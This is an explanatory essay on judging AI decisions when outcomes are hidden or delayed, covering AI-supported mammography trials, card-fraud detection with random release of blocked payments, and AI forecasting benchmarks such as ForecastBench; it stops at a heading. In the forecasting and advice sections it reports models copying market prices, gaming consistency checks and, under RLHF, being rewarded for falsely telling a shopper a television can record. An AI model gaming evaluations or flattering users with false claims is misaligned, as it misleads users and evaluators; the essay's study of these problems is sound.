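The researchers had decided in advance to call AI-supported reading non-inferior if they could rule out an interval-cancer rate more than 20 percent above that of standard reading. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below 1.20, so AI-supported reading met the criterion for non-inferiority. But the interval also includes 1, so the trial doesn't show that AI support reduces interval cancers. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that the result is compatible with anything from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more interval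 cancers per 1,000 women.

Commentators interpret the 12 percent reduction differently. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), calls it a clinically relevant improvement. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, written by an expert panel, welcomes the reduction but notes that it is not statistically significant, which is the safer reading. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89) or larger than two centimetres (38 against 48). These counts are encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues report them only descriptively.

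The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, out of about 52,000 clear readings in each. More than 99.8 percent of clear readings in both groups have therefore been right so far. This percentage is a poor measure of accuracy because cancer is rare. Someone who cleared every woman in the control group without looking would have been right 99.3 percent of the time. The trial therefore had to compare rates of interval cancer between two large groups.

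### What two years of follow-up leaves open

Sensitivity rose significantly, from 73.8 to 80.5 percent. Most of that rise comes from the extra cancers found at screening. If the AI group had had as many interval cancers as the control group (93), its sensitivity would still have been 78.4 percent. The value of the improvement therefore depends on the value of those extra detections. Some of them may be *overdiagnosis*, the detection of cancers that would never have caused symptoms in the woman's lifetime.

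Because the trial assigned women at random, both groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. By the end of follow-up, doctors knew of about 420 in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Chance may explain part of this 65-cancer gap. The rest must be either cancers still undiscovered in the control group or cancers found in the AI group that would never have caused symptoms. If AI support merely finds cancers earlier, the control group should catch up in later screening rounds. If a gap remains after many years, overdiagnosis becomes the likelier explanation.

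The European panel takes the small, node-negative tumours as a sign of real benefit. They fit early detection, but overdiagnosed tumours would often look the same. The high-grade in situ cancers are somewhat better evidence because they are more likely to progress. No individual case can show whether finding the cancer helped, because doctors treat the cancers they find and never see what would have happened without treatment (the problem of selective labels again).

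The trial can't show whether AI support prevents deaths from breast cancer either. Two years is too short for that, and Miranda Gómez notes that the study did not evaluate long-term outcomes or cost-effectiveness. It also tested only one AI system on one type of mammography machine in one country, with moderately to highly experienced radiologists. A programme with less experienced staff would rely more on its single readers than the Swedish one did.

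Even the 80.5 percent figure will probably fall. It counts interval cancers as misses, but if the radiologist overlooked a slow-growing tumour that was then found in the next screening round, the original reading still counts as correctly clear. In the Dutch data, there were almost twice as many cancers found after the interval cancers as there were interval cancers.

### When the software saw something and the radiologists did not

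Sometimes software flags an examination that radiologists judge normal, and the woman later develops cancer. Van Winkel and colleagues looked for such cases by running the Transpara version used in MASAI on the old Dutch mammograms. Allegretto reports in *AI shows promise as second reader in breast cancer screening* that the software flagged 61 (21 percent) of the 289 mammograms that preceded an interval cancer or a later one. Radiologists had cleared at least 52 of those 61 women.

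By the time of diagnosis, 57 of the 61 cancers (93 percent) were invasive, compared with 67 percent of those found at screening. Radboudumc quotes Van Winkel as concluding that in such cases "the AI was right earlier". That may be true of many of them, but the later cancer alone isn't enough to establish it.

A radiologist facing a flag needs to know what share of flagged women go on to develop cancer. The 21 percent is instead the share of later cancers that had been flagged. *Mammography Study Shows Elevated Future Breast Cancer Risk* (Hall, 2025) reports on a Korean study of 82,899 women that gives some idea of the share the radiologist needs. Women whom the software flagged and the radiologist cleared had 2.3 times the five-year cancer risk of women whom both had cleared. Among the flagged and cleared women with dense breasts, just over 19 in 1,000, or about 2 percent, developed cancer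 within five years.

The flag can't be credited with all 19 either, because 5.9 in 1,000 women developed cancer after both the software and the radiologist had cleared them. The exact rates won't apply to a European programme, because the women came from a single centre, were 43 years old on average and mostly had dense breasts. But wherever cancer is rare, software can flag a good share of the women who later develop it, even though the great majority of the women it flags stay healthy.

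A high score may also have been unrelated to the cancer that followed. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* examined 18 interval cancers in American patients with earlier breast surgery or biopsy clips. The tool had given 10 of the preceding mammograms an intermediate or elevated score, but in 7 of those 10 it had marked a different part of the breast. A count based only on scores would therefore give ten early warnings instead of three.

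Ten cases are very few, and the software did better in larger studies. In a Swedish study from 2021, summarised in *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, 143 of 429 interval cancers had received the highest risk score at the preceding screening. In 83 of those 143, the software had marked the right place and the images showed at least minimal signs of cancer in retrospect. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* found that 38 percent of interval cancers in Norway had scores in the top tenth, far more than chance would produce. However, the study did not compare the marks with the site of the tumour, so the share of cancers the software actually located early must be lower than 38 percent unless every mark was correct.

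Even if the mark was in the right place, there may have been nothing for a radiologist to see. In another Norwegian study, *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed the screening images of 46 interval cancers. They classed 19 as true negatives, 19 as showing minimal signs, and 8 as false negatives. They knew that cancer had followed, which makes faint signs easier to find, so 8 is more likely too high than too low. The Korean researchers suggest that some of the software's flags reflected cancers invisible on a mammogram, or changes that were not yet cancer. In the second case, the software would have detected a risk of cancer, and a radiologist who wrote "no cancer" that day would have been correct.

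Clearing a woman can be reasonable even if she had a tumour. Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026) report in *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* that slightly less than 90 percent of mammograms with AI scores in the top 5 percent do not represent cancer. They reviewed 120 examinations that two AI systems had both placed in this group but both radiologists had cleared at the time, with no cancer found in up to six years afterwards. In about 70 percent of these, the software had marked calcifications, specks of calcium that are common in healthy breasts.

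The reviewers rated 93 percent of these images as normal when they could compare them with earlier mammograms, but only 58 percent when they couldn't. They knew that none of the women had developed cancer, which probably raised both figures but doesn't explain the gap between them. A radiologist who clears a flag because the specks look the same as at the last screening has a good reason, even if the woman turns out to be one of the few who later develop cancer.

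### What becomes of a dismissed flag

In the German study, AI flags went straight to a consensus conference, where two readers and a programme director discussed them with the AI results visible. The software added 861 examinations that neither radiologist had referred. The conference recalled 149 of the women, 10 of whom had cancer. It dismissed the other 712 flags. Under the study's rules, those women count as negative and return to routine screening after two years.

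Finding ten cancers is a real gain, though the nine invasive ones were all of a type that usually grows slowly. The software also gave scores below the cutoff to 13 cancers that radiologists found, including four that were triple-negative, an aggressive type.

Radiologists may be too quick to dismiss such flags. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial with nearly 55,000 women, they were up to three times more likely to trust a human reader's suspicion than a flag from the software, according to Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling*. Some of this caution is reasonable. In the German study, one in 86 of the flags that only the software raised led to a cancer, compared with one in 13 of the examinations that radiologists referred. This comparison puts the software at a disadvantage, though, because the radiologists' cases include the obvious tumours that it also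 flagged.

The ScreenTrustMRI trial comes closest to keeping an AI flag under review, neither dismissing it nor recalling the woman at once. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes how researchers approached women who had a negative mammogram but an AI score in the top 6.9 percent. They randomly assigned those who agreed to take part to either an MRI scan or no scan. The main outcome is advanced breast cancer within 27 months of the original screening. The women without a scan are as important as those with one, because they show what happens after a high score when nobody follows it up.

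Giving every flagged woman an extra MRI scan would take far more capacity than most programmes have, and recalling them all would also be costly. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reports on an American-style risk classification in which the "intermediate" category produced 7,365 false positives, about twice as many as the "elevated" category. The researchers warn that recalls would rise markedly if radiologists felt obliged to act on every intermediate flag. Offering an earlier repeat mammogram only to women with the highest scores would be cheaper, but someone would first have to show that it finds cancers soon enough to matter.

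Screening programmes could also use cancers found later to correct the cutoff. Martiniussen and colleagues say only that their findings may help to refine thresholds. Lehnen and colleagues tried a different rule on their own data. It dropped the weaker flags based only on calcifications and added some masses that had scored just below the cutoff. With this rule, the software would have caught 107 of the 115 cancers instead of 102, but it would have sent 1,759 examinations to the conference instead of 1,223. They devised the rule after seeing which cancers the software had missed, so it needs testing on other women. They also based it only on cancers found at screening. Neither paper reports a programme that has changed its threshold because of cancers found later.

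The 712 dismissed flags would be a good place to start. On a two-year schedule, the women whose flags were dismissed were due back between August 2025 and February 2026. Their new mammograms and any interval cancers could show how many of the flags were early warnings, if somebody kept the original marks and compares them with where the tumours appeared.

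## AI fraud flags on card payments

When a payment company blocks a card payment, it can't tell from its records whether the customer was a thief or an honest person who gave up and bought the item elsewhere. Blocked payments are thus another case of selective labels. By contrast, when radiologists dismiss an AI flag, the woman normally comes back for another mammogram, which someone can compare with the first. If the company approves a payment, it learns whether it was fraudulent, but that can take months.

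### From score to chargeback

Stripe processes payments for online businesses. Stripe's *How we built it* says that the company's fraud system, Radar, assesses more than 1,000 characteristics of a payment and, in under 100 milliseconds, allows it, blocks it or sends it for additional security checks. In a 2018 talk, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat, then a manager at Stripe, says the model predicts whether a payment will be charged back for fraud. Businesses could also add their own rules and send payments of intermediate risk to people for review.

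If the company approves a fraudulent payment, the thief gets the goods. When the cardholder notices the charge and disputes it, the card processor takes the money back from the seller, which is called a *chargeback*. *TRIDENT-Seq* (2026) notes that this can happen months after the payment. If the payment was honest, normally nothing happens, so most of the ground truth about approved payments is the absence of a dispute. Companies count this as proof of honesty once enough time has passed, although some fraud goes undisputed because the cardholder never reads their statements.

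A review can show sooner whether a flagged payment was fraudulent, because an investigator can phone the cardholder and ask. If the payment is blocked, the truth usually stays unknown. Tax, de Vries and colleagues at Booking.com point out in *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) that automatic blocking prevents the fraud reports that would otherwise have come from outside, for instance from card issuers.

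### Quick answers and slow ones

Fraud detection researchers long assumed that they could find out almost at once whether each payment was fraudulent. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2015) dropped that assumption in *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information*. They believed they were the first to study the problem with answers arriving as they do in practice. Investigators check the riskiest payments and quickly provide a few answers, while the rest come later, depending on whether cardholders dispute the payments.

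Researchers replayed 21.8 million payments by European cardholders from September 2013 to January 2014, of which 0.19 percent were fraudulent. Each day the system could send investigators 100 alerts, and it received the correct labels for all other payments after seven days. When they trained one classifier on the investigators' labels and the delayed labels together, 56 percent of its alerts were frauds. When they trained a separate classifier on each set and averaged the two probabilities, the figure rose to 70 percent. On a second set of payments, from 2014, it rose from 56 to 66 percent.

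The pooled classifier did worse because about 160,000 late answers a day outweighed 100 quick ones. The quick answers were the most recent, and they concerned the kind of suspicious payment that the system had to rank. Delays in practice can be longer than those in this experiment. According to Manapat, Stripe waited 60 days for disputes to come in before using payments for training, so a model that went live at the end of December had been trained on nothing later than October.

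*Credit Card Fraud Detection*, a longer study by the same group, covers more than 75 million payments. It tests importance weighting, which tries to correct the bias in the investigators' answers by giving less weight to kinds of payment that are over-represented in the sample. The weighting made the alerts less precise. Investigators see only the riskiest payments, so the over-represented payments that lost weight were the probable frauds. Weighting did work when the researchers picked payments at random from those above €500, because the weights then had to correct only for the amount.

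Their model scored only payments that had already been authorised, so the study leaves out those that earlier rules had blocked. Newer work still has this gap. The test data in *SR-Fraud* (2026) consist of 16,140 payments that an earlier stage of the system had allowed, 813 of them fraudulent.

Recent research has also looked for signs, available before the disputes arrive, that a fraud detector is getting worse. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) discusses PRODEM, a method that Lebichot and colleagues published in 2025 and tested on Mastercard data. It says PRODEM proves that this decline can be estimated early, but that the estimates are monthly, which is too coarse for daily or weekly decisions, and that nobody has established how far to trust them.

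### Estimating the disputes still to come

A simpler correction uses only data on how quickly past disputes arrived. Suppose 60 percent of disputes usually arrive within 30 days of payment. Of 10,000 payments made 30 days ago, customers have disputed 60, or 0.6 percent. If those are 60 percent of the eventual total, customers will dispute 60 / 0.6 = 100 payments, or 1 percent, and about 40 disputes are still to come.

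The company can combine payments of different ages in one estimate. Suppose it adds 10,000 payments from ten days ago, and only 25 percent of disputes usually arrive by day 10. It counts the older group as 6,000 fully observed payments and the newer group as 2,500. If the older group has 60 disputes and the newer group has 25, the estimated dispute rate is 85 / 8,500, again 1.0 percent.

The correction also magnifies random variation. With 60 disputes, the eventual rate could plausibly lie between 0.75 and 1.25 percent. The younger group alone would give a range of roughly 0.6 to 1.4 percent.

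This calculation assumes that the share of disputes arriving by a given day is the same for new payments as for old ones. Suppose banks start sending customers an alert after every purchase, and 75 percent of disputes now arrive within 30 days. The company sees that 0.75 percent of payments were disputed in that time, divides by the outdated 0.6 and reports a fraud rate of 1.25 percent. Fraud seems to have risen by a quarter, but customers are only disputing payments sooner. The company can catch this error by checking whether the ratio of ten-day to 30-day disputes has changed.

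In *Learning Classifiers under Delayed Feedback with a Time Window Assumption*, Yasui and Kato (2022) formally state the assumptions for online advertising, where a purchase may follow long after a click. One is that every label is correct after some deadline. The other, which they call stationarity, is that cases with the same features and the same age have the same chance of showing a positive label in every period. The simple correction assumes less than stationarity, since it allows the rate of fraud to change as long as the timing doesn't.

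Even a stable average can mislead if some kinds of fraud come to light faster than others. Suppose half of all disputes concern large payments and half concern small ones, and that 80 percent of the large-payment disputes and 40 percent of the small-payment disputes arrive by day 30. Overall, 60 percent arrive by then. If fraud on small payments then doubles, the true fraud rate rises from 1.0 to 1.5 percent, but dividing the day-30 rate by 60 percent gives only 1.33 percent. Separate estimates for large and small payments would fix this.

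*Delay Complexity Dimension* (2026) argues that delay provides information as well as causing a loss of data, because a case in which nothing has happened for a week is less likely to ever turn out positive. In the example, a new payment has a 1.0 percent chance of ending in a dispute, which falls to 0.4 percent after 30 days without one.

### Releasing some blocked payments at random

Waiting does not reveal whether a blocked payment was honest. To find out how many were, a company has to let through some payments it would otherwise block. It must choose them at random, because staff would pick the ones that looked harmless.

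Suppose the software is about to block 1,000 payments. The company releases 50 of them at random, waits until the disputes are in, and finds that 10 were fraudulent. This suggests that 20 percent of the 1,000 are fraudulent, so blocking them all would have refused about 800 honest payments. With only 50 releases, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of fraud runs from roughly 11 to 33 percent, which means between 670 and 890 honest payments. Even at the low end, most of the blocks would be mistakes. The company also has to allow for late disputes among the released payments. If only 6 of the 10 frauds have come to light by day 30, a company that stops counting then will put the share of fraud at 12 percent.

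The general method is *inverse probability weighting*. Each released payment counts 1/p times, where p was its probability of release, so each of the 50 counts as 20. On average, each payment then contributes p × 1/p = 1, as if the company had observed every payment once. The method requires that every payment had some chance of release and that the company recorded that chance. In the system Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe, investigators checked only the top 100 alerts, so most payments had no chance of selection and weighting cannot correct for their absence.

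Manapat explained Stripe's use of the method with invented figures. Of a million payments, 100,000 score above the blocking threshold. The company lets 5 percent of these through, and 4,000 of the 5,000 turn out to be fraudulent, which suggests 80,000 frauds among the 100,000. Another 10,000 frauds score below the threshold. The model therefore catches 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89 percent. If the company had blocked all 100,000 payments, it would have seen only the 10,000 frauds that the model missed.

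Random releases also help to train the next model. Manapat describes a company that retrains its model after a year, using the same method and amount of data, and gets a much worse one. He explains that the first model had been blocking the most recognisable frauds, so the second could not be trained on them. With random releases, the company can train on a weighted sample that resembles the payments it would have seen without any blocking.

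Releasing a uniform 5 percent of flagged payments is wasteful, because a payment with the maximum score is almost certainly fraudulent and releasing it teaches the company little. Manapat recommends releasing many payments just above the threshold and very few at the top, perhaps one in 1,000 or 10,000. This saves money but makes the estimate less stable. A payment released with a probability of 1 in 10,000 counts as 10,000 payments in the estimate, so Stripe's first running 90-day estimate jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the window.

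A thief whose card is declined will try again. If the system makes a new draw each time, with a 5 percent chance of allowing the payment, ten attempts give him a 40 percent chance of success. The attempts also aren't independent, which makes the statistics unreliable. Manapat's solution to the statistical problem is to make one draw for the whole checkout session and allow or block everything in it, which also keeps the thief from gaining extra chances by retrying within the session.

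Published figures on blocked fraud are hard to interpret without such an experiment. Stripe says Radar wrongly blocks 0.1 percent of legitimate payments, or about 1,000 in every million. If Radar blocked 2,000 payments per million, half of them would be legitimate. Stripe's *Reduce fraud without adding unnecessary friction at checkout* claims Radar blocked $110 billion in fraud in 2025. Nobody saw what would have happened to most of those payments, so the figure must either rest on an estimate or count every blocked payment as fraud.

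Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, studies how long to keep accepting applicants in a simplified case where they all look alike and an unknown, fixed share of them turn out well. If later gains count for less than earlier ones, the best policy is lenient at first, becomes stricter as evidence accumulates, and may eventually stop accepting anyone for good. If all future gains count equally, the best policy always keeps accepting some applicants. The second result seems the better guide to how long a company should keep releasing payments, because the share of honest payments can change, and a company that has stopped releasing payments won't notice.

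### Evidence that has gone stale

By the time the disputes have come in, both corrections describe payments from weeks or months ago. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that data alone can't close this gap. The software's decisions on today's payments, whose outcomes nobody knows yet, could all be right or all be wrong, and today's records would look the same. Any guarantee about current payments therefore needs an assumption about how fast things change.

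Deng's procedure requires the company to state in advance how fast it assumes the error rate could rise. Analysts audit randomly chosen payments, and the software may approve or block payments in a given score range on its own only if the audits show that the error rate, plus an allowance for the audits' age, stays within a set limit. Suppose at most 1 percent of automatically approved payments may be fraudulent, the company allows for a rise of 0.01 percentage points a day, and its audits are 60 days old on average. The allowance is then 0.6 points, so the audits must show a rate below 0.4 percent. By Deng's formula, a single test at 95 percent confidence would require 748 audits with no fraud, compared with 299 if the rate did not change over time. If the audits are 100 days old, the allowance equals the entire limit, and no number of audits is enough.

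Deng tested the procedure with simulated audits on three public datasets, assuming no change over time. The software could handle between 67 and 84 percent of cases on its own. But in the dataset where it handled 81 percent, people still had to look at 43 percent of all cases, because many of the software's decisions needed auditing. If the company audits few decisions, it must wait longer before it can automate anything, but if it audits very many, its analysts save little work. The simulation also relied on known labels, so it left out the mistakes that real analysts sometimes make.

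### Knowingly letting fraud through

The objection to random release is that the company approves payments it believes to be fraudulent. In the example, the company let ten thieves get their goods when it could have stopped them all. Manapat describes a budget, such as $10,000 a month, for fraud that the company intentionally incurs. But he also says that the seller bears the loss from a chargeback, so unless the payment company reimburses the seller, the seller is paying for the information the company gains.

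The objection leaves out the harm that blocking does. Tax and colleagues count lost income from honest customers as a cost of wrong blocks, along with damage to the firm's reputation, which is hard to put a figure on. The 50 releases let 40 honest people buy what they wanted and let 10 frauds through. If a fraud costs the seller $80 and an honest sale earns $10, the sample cost 10 × $80 − 40 × $10 = $400. If an honest sale earns $20, the sample cost nothing. If it earns more than $20, blocking these payments was losing the seller money, and the seller could only have learned this by releasing some of them.

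For ordinary purchases this seems a good enough answer, as long as the company covers the losses and releases no more flagged payments than it needs. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many releases, which would let through about 40 frauds instead of 10.

The company can also limit the loss by releasing only payments below a certain amount, but then it learns nothing about the larger ones. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 payments exceed the cap, and the company again estimates 20 percent fraud among the other 800 from those it releases. That makes 160 frauds among the small payments. The large ones may have a different fraud rate and could include anywhere from 0 to 200 frauds, so the overall share is between 16 and 36 percent.

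A third response is to give randomly chosen payments an extra review instead of releasing them. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, 2021) studies a system that learns the truth only when it declines to decide and passes the case on. The paper's method passes on a random share of the cases where its remaining candidate rules disagree, and discards any rule that the answers prove wrong. When the method is set to balance extra reviews against mistakes, four times as many cases require only about twice as many extra reviews, and the upper limit on mistakes also roughly doubles.

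Such a review helps an honest customer, since a phone call can let the purchase go through, but it is hard to find the staff. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues thought it unacceptable to make investigators check large numbers of payments that might be uninteresting. In a later study, they added that investigators would ignore such requests, because each one displaces a riskier case. That objection seems too strong for a small sample. If five of the 100 daily checks were random, they would replace the five least suspicious alerts, and probably no more than three or four of those would have been frauds. Reviews also work only if the investigator can find out the truth. An investigator who can't reach the cardholder and relies on the same signals as the software will mostly repeat its mistakes.

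These replies depend on the harm being small, or on someone being able to find the truth without allowing it. Neither holds in some other settings with selective labels. Wei's examples include bail, where a released defendant may commit another crime. A court that released at random some of the people it considered dangerous would learn how often it was wrong, but their victims would suffer harm that can't be capped or refunded. Some payments are similar. If a bank suspects that a transfer will fund violence, or will send a pensioner's savings to a swindler from whom they can't be recovered, it shouldn't let the transfer through to improve an estimate.

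The bank can let customers contest a block. That helps those who succeed, but it doesn't reveal the error rate, because many honest people will give up. If 30 of 1,000 refused customers appeal and win, at least 3 percent of the refusals were wrong, but the bank can't tell from appeals alone whether the true share is 3 percent or 80 percent.

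## AI forecasts and advice, scored before and after the outcome

People can usually find out whether a forecast came true even if they acted on it, whereas blocking a payment hides whether it was honest. If a model gives an 80 percent chance that a central bank will cut interest rates in December, everyone finds out in December whether the bank cut them, whatever they did in the meantime. But someone choosing a forecasting model this week can't wait to see whether its forecasts for 2028 come true, so researchers also score forecasts early, against something other than the outcome.

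### Scoring a forecast against the crowd

ForecastBench is a public test of AI forecasting run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Many of its questions come from sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus, where people bet on future events or estimate their probability. Until one of these questions resolved, the test originally scored each forecast against the crowd's forecast from the day before (Karger, Chen and colleagues, *ForecastBench*, 2024). Once the answer was official, it replaced that score with one based on the actual outcome.

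The measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50 percent gets 0.25.

Suppose a model forecasts 0.8 and the market price, which serves as the crowd's forecast, is 0.6. The interim score is (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04, which looks excellent. If the event does not happen, the final score is 0.8² = 0.64, sixteen times as high. The table adds two other forecasters who answer the same question.

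| Forecast | Interim score at a price of 0.6 | Final score if it doesn't happen | Final score if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.64 |

The forecaster who said 0.2 ranks last until the question resolves, then first if the event doesn't happen. The interim ranking could still be correct. If the true probability was 0.6, the three forecasters' expected final scores were 0.28, 0.24 and 0.40, each exactly 0.24 above the interim score. In that case, the interim score ranks them correctly, and more reliably than the final score, because it leaves out the luck of a single outcome.

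An error in the crowd's forecast can make the interim score rank the wrong forecaster higher. With forecasts of 0.8 and 0.2, this happens whenever the true probability is below 0.5, the midpoint between them. The crowd's forecast only has to be too high by a little more than 0.1.

Early scoring also changes a forecaster's incentives. Someone who believes the chance is 0.2 does best under the ordinary Brier score by reporting 0.2, but under the interim score by reporting their best guess of tomorrow's price. A model selected on interim scores would therefore learn to predict the crowd, and those scores wouldn't show whether it could predict the outcome better than the crowd.

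Karger and colleagues defend using the price as a stand-in for the outcome because crowd forecasts tend towards the truth as the resolution date approaches. Later data support them. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous outside analysis of ForecastBench, covers 3,175 resolved questions. The price ten days before forecasts were due had a Brier score of 0.0843, and the price on the due date had a score of 0.0767, so ten days of news and trading removed about 9 percent of the error. Because ForecastBench updated its scores nightly, a forecast's score could also worsen in stages. If the price in the example falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and then to 0.05, the interim score of the 0.8 forecast rises from 0.04 to 0.25 and then to 0.56, close to its final value.

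### How the rankings moved

Superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, came first in ForecastBench's first ranking with a score of 0.096. The general public scored 0.121 and the best AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122. These figures mixed final scores with interim ones. The leading models had also seen a recent crowd forecast for each market question. This helped them greatly on questions where ForecastBench scored forecasts by their distance from a newer crowd forecast. The best model without that information scored 0.136.

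By October 2025 the public had dropped from second place to 22nd, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger in *How well can large language models predict the future?* Many new models had joined and FRI had changed the scoring method, so it would be wrong to attribute the drop to real scores replacing interim ones. The best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, against 0.081 for the superforecasters. But on market questions it had mostly copied the prices in its prompt. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, and 26 of 122 matched them exactly.

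The new method adjusts for how hard each question was. On market questions, it subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecast's. In the example, the market scores 0.36 if the event doesn't happen, so the 0.8 forecast scores 0.28 worse than the market and the 0.2 forecast scores 0.32 better. Anyone who submits the current price gets exactly zero. The market price, which had been used in place of the outcome on open questions, became the baseline for scoring forecasts on resolved ones.

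Dominus tested 527 entries on their resolved market questions and found that 442 did significantly worse than the market price. None did significantly better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. The superforecasters and a system from Cassi AI came closest. Someone who has to act before the event, and can look up a price on a busy market, would therefore usually do better to use that price than a model's forecast.

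In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)'s *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi AI's system ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, the first time any AI system had done so. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts all dated from July 2024, and that the forecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated them. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but its point about the dates is fair. FRI concedes that its comparison, which spans two years, becomes less reliable with time, and it planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

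A final score can also appear to change after the outcome is known. Since March 2026 the leaderboard has used the Brier Index. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) defines it as 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better. Between April and August the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, though they had not made a new forecast in two years. Dominus traces the fall to a change in the pool of questions. The index adds the average difficulty of all resolved market questions back to each forecaster's adjusted score, and that average had risen by 37 percent. This lowered everyone's index and did not change the ranking on market questions, but a reader who compared only the April and August figures would have thought the superforecasters were getting worse.

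FRI waits 50 days before it adds a new model to the main leaderboard. Even then, Dominus reports that in FRI's own stability analysis only about 70 percent of the models in the top quarter on market questions stay there. A preliminary leaderboard appears after about ten days. It uses only resolved questions about statistics such as share prices and counts of riots, so it needs no crowd price. In July, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on this preliminary leaderboard. Its scores are based on real outcomes, but they favour models that are good at short-range questions about data series, so they are weaker evidence of how well a model would advise on a war or an election next year.

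Scoring forecasts against more outcomes doesn't always show which model is better. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, compared nine AI agents on 1,430 questions that all of them had answered. In 14 of the 36 pairings, it could not establish which agent was more accurate.

### Forecasts that contradict each other

Most business and policy decisions have no betting market. Evaluators can still check a model's forecasts against one another without waiting for an outcome, because the probabilities have to be consistent.

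Suppose a model gives a 0.6 chance that the central bank cuts rates in December, and a 0.5 chance that house prices rise in the spring if it does. The chance of both must be 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If the model gives 0.4 instead, a trader who can buy and sell bets at prices set by these probabilities can profit whatever happens. He sells a bet that pays $1 if both events happen for $0.40. He buys a bet that pays $1 if house prices rise for $0.50, with a refund if there is no cut, and a bet that pays $0.50 if there is a cut for $0.30. The trades cost him $0.40 overall. If both events happen, he collects $1.50 and owes $1. If only the cut happens, he collects $0.50, and if there is no cut, he gets his $0.50 refund. He is left with $0.50 in every case, a profit of $0.10.

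Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used this kind of guaranteed profit to measure how inconsistent a forecaster is, and compared that measure with the Brier score. Models that contradicted themselves less tended to forecast more accurately, and the correlation was strong for two of the checks, both on conditional probabilities like those in the example.

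This makes consistency useful for choosing between models before any answers are in, but it is weak evidence about a particular forecast. The trader's profit proves that at least one of the three probabilities is wrong, but not which one. A consistent set can also be wrong. A model that answers 0.9, 0.9 and 0.81 passes the check, but if the bank then leaves rates unchanged, the model's first forecast scores 0.81.

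The correlation between consistency and accuracy may also arise because more capable models do better at both. Karger and colleagues found that a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two chatbot answers, had a correlation of −0.68 with its Brier score, where lower is better. A general ranking may therefore already provide some of the information that a consistency check does. Paleka and colleagues warn that a stronger model may have a worse Brier score simply because its training data end earlier, which complicates any comparison between consistency and accuracy.

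ForecastBench gives some independent reason to look at combined events in particular. On a set of questions that included pairs of events, the best model scored 0.130 (lower is better). The superforecasters had not forecast the pairs, so Karger and colleagues multiplied their separate probabilities as if the events were unrelated. Despite this disadvantage, the superforecasters scored 0.076, and their lead over the best model was about twice as large as on single events.

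A developer would spoil the check by training a model to pass it, because the model could remove the contradiction by changing 0.4 to 0.3 without getting any better at forecasting interest rates.

### Rating advice before or after it is used

Advice contains forecasts too. A shop assistant who recommends a television is predicting that the customer will be glad to own it. Chatbot developers commonly train their models on human ratings of the answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters usually score an answer before anyone has acted on it.

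Suppose a customer wants a television that can record programmes, and the one in stock can't. The customer can't check, and gives the chatbot 5 out of 5 if it says the television can record, but 3 if it admits that the television can't. Training on these ratings rewards the false claim. An immediate rating measures how good the customer *expects* the purchase to be, and the chatbot can raise that expectation without improving the purchase.

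*RLHS* (Liang et al., 2025) compared models trained on immediate ratings of their advice with models trained on ratings given after the rater saw a simulation of what would follow from it. The tasks included advising shoppers. For example, a rater might give 5 to a false claim that a television can record, but 1 after seeing the customer get it home and fail to record anything.

Across three advisory tasks, the models trained on the later ratings gave their users significantly more real benefit than those trained on immediate ones, and experiments with human participants supported this. User satisfaction also stayed high. Liang and colleagues found some evidence that the improvement carries over to tasks the model was not trained on.

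A simulation can remove the reward for lying even though its outcomes aren't ground truth and whoever builds it can be wrong about what would have happened. If it exposes a share s of false claims, a false claim earns 5(1 − s) + 1s = 5 − 4s on average, which is less than the 3 for honesty when s is above one half.

The objection is much stronger if the simulation misses the same kind of claim every time. A simulation that looks up the television's specifications will expose the false claim about recording, but one that relies on the chatbot's description will show the customer happily recording, and the chatbot will still get a high rating for the lie. A simulation will also miss claims whose truth comes out after it ends. If it covers only the first week, a chatbot can still promise that the set will last ten years and get a 5. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may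 not be enough for advice whose effects unfold over many stages.

A seller could test a simulation by asking a sample of real customers for a second rating some months after the purchase. Those ratings would be imperfect, since angry customers may be more likely to reply, and a rater who knows the outcome may blame good advice for bad luck. Still, if the simulated ratings for a certain kind of claim are much higher than the real ones, the seller knows what the simulation is missing.

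### Training on what actually happened

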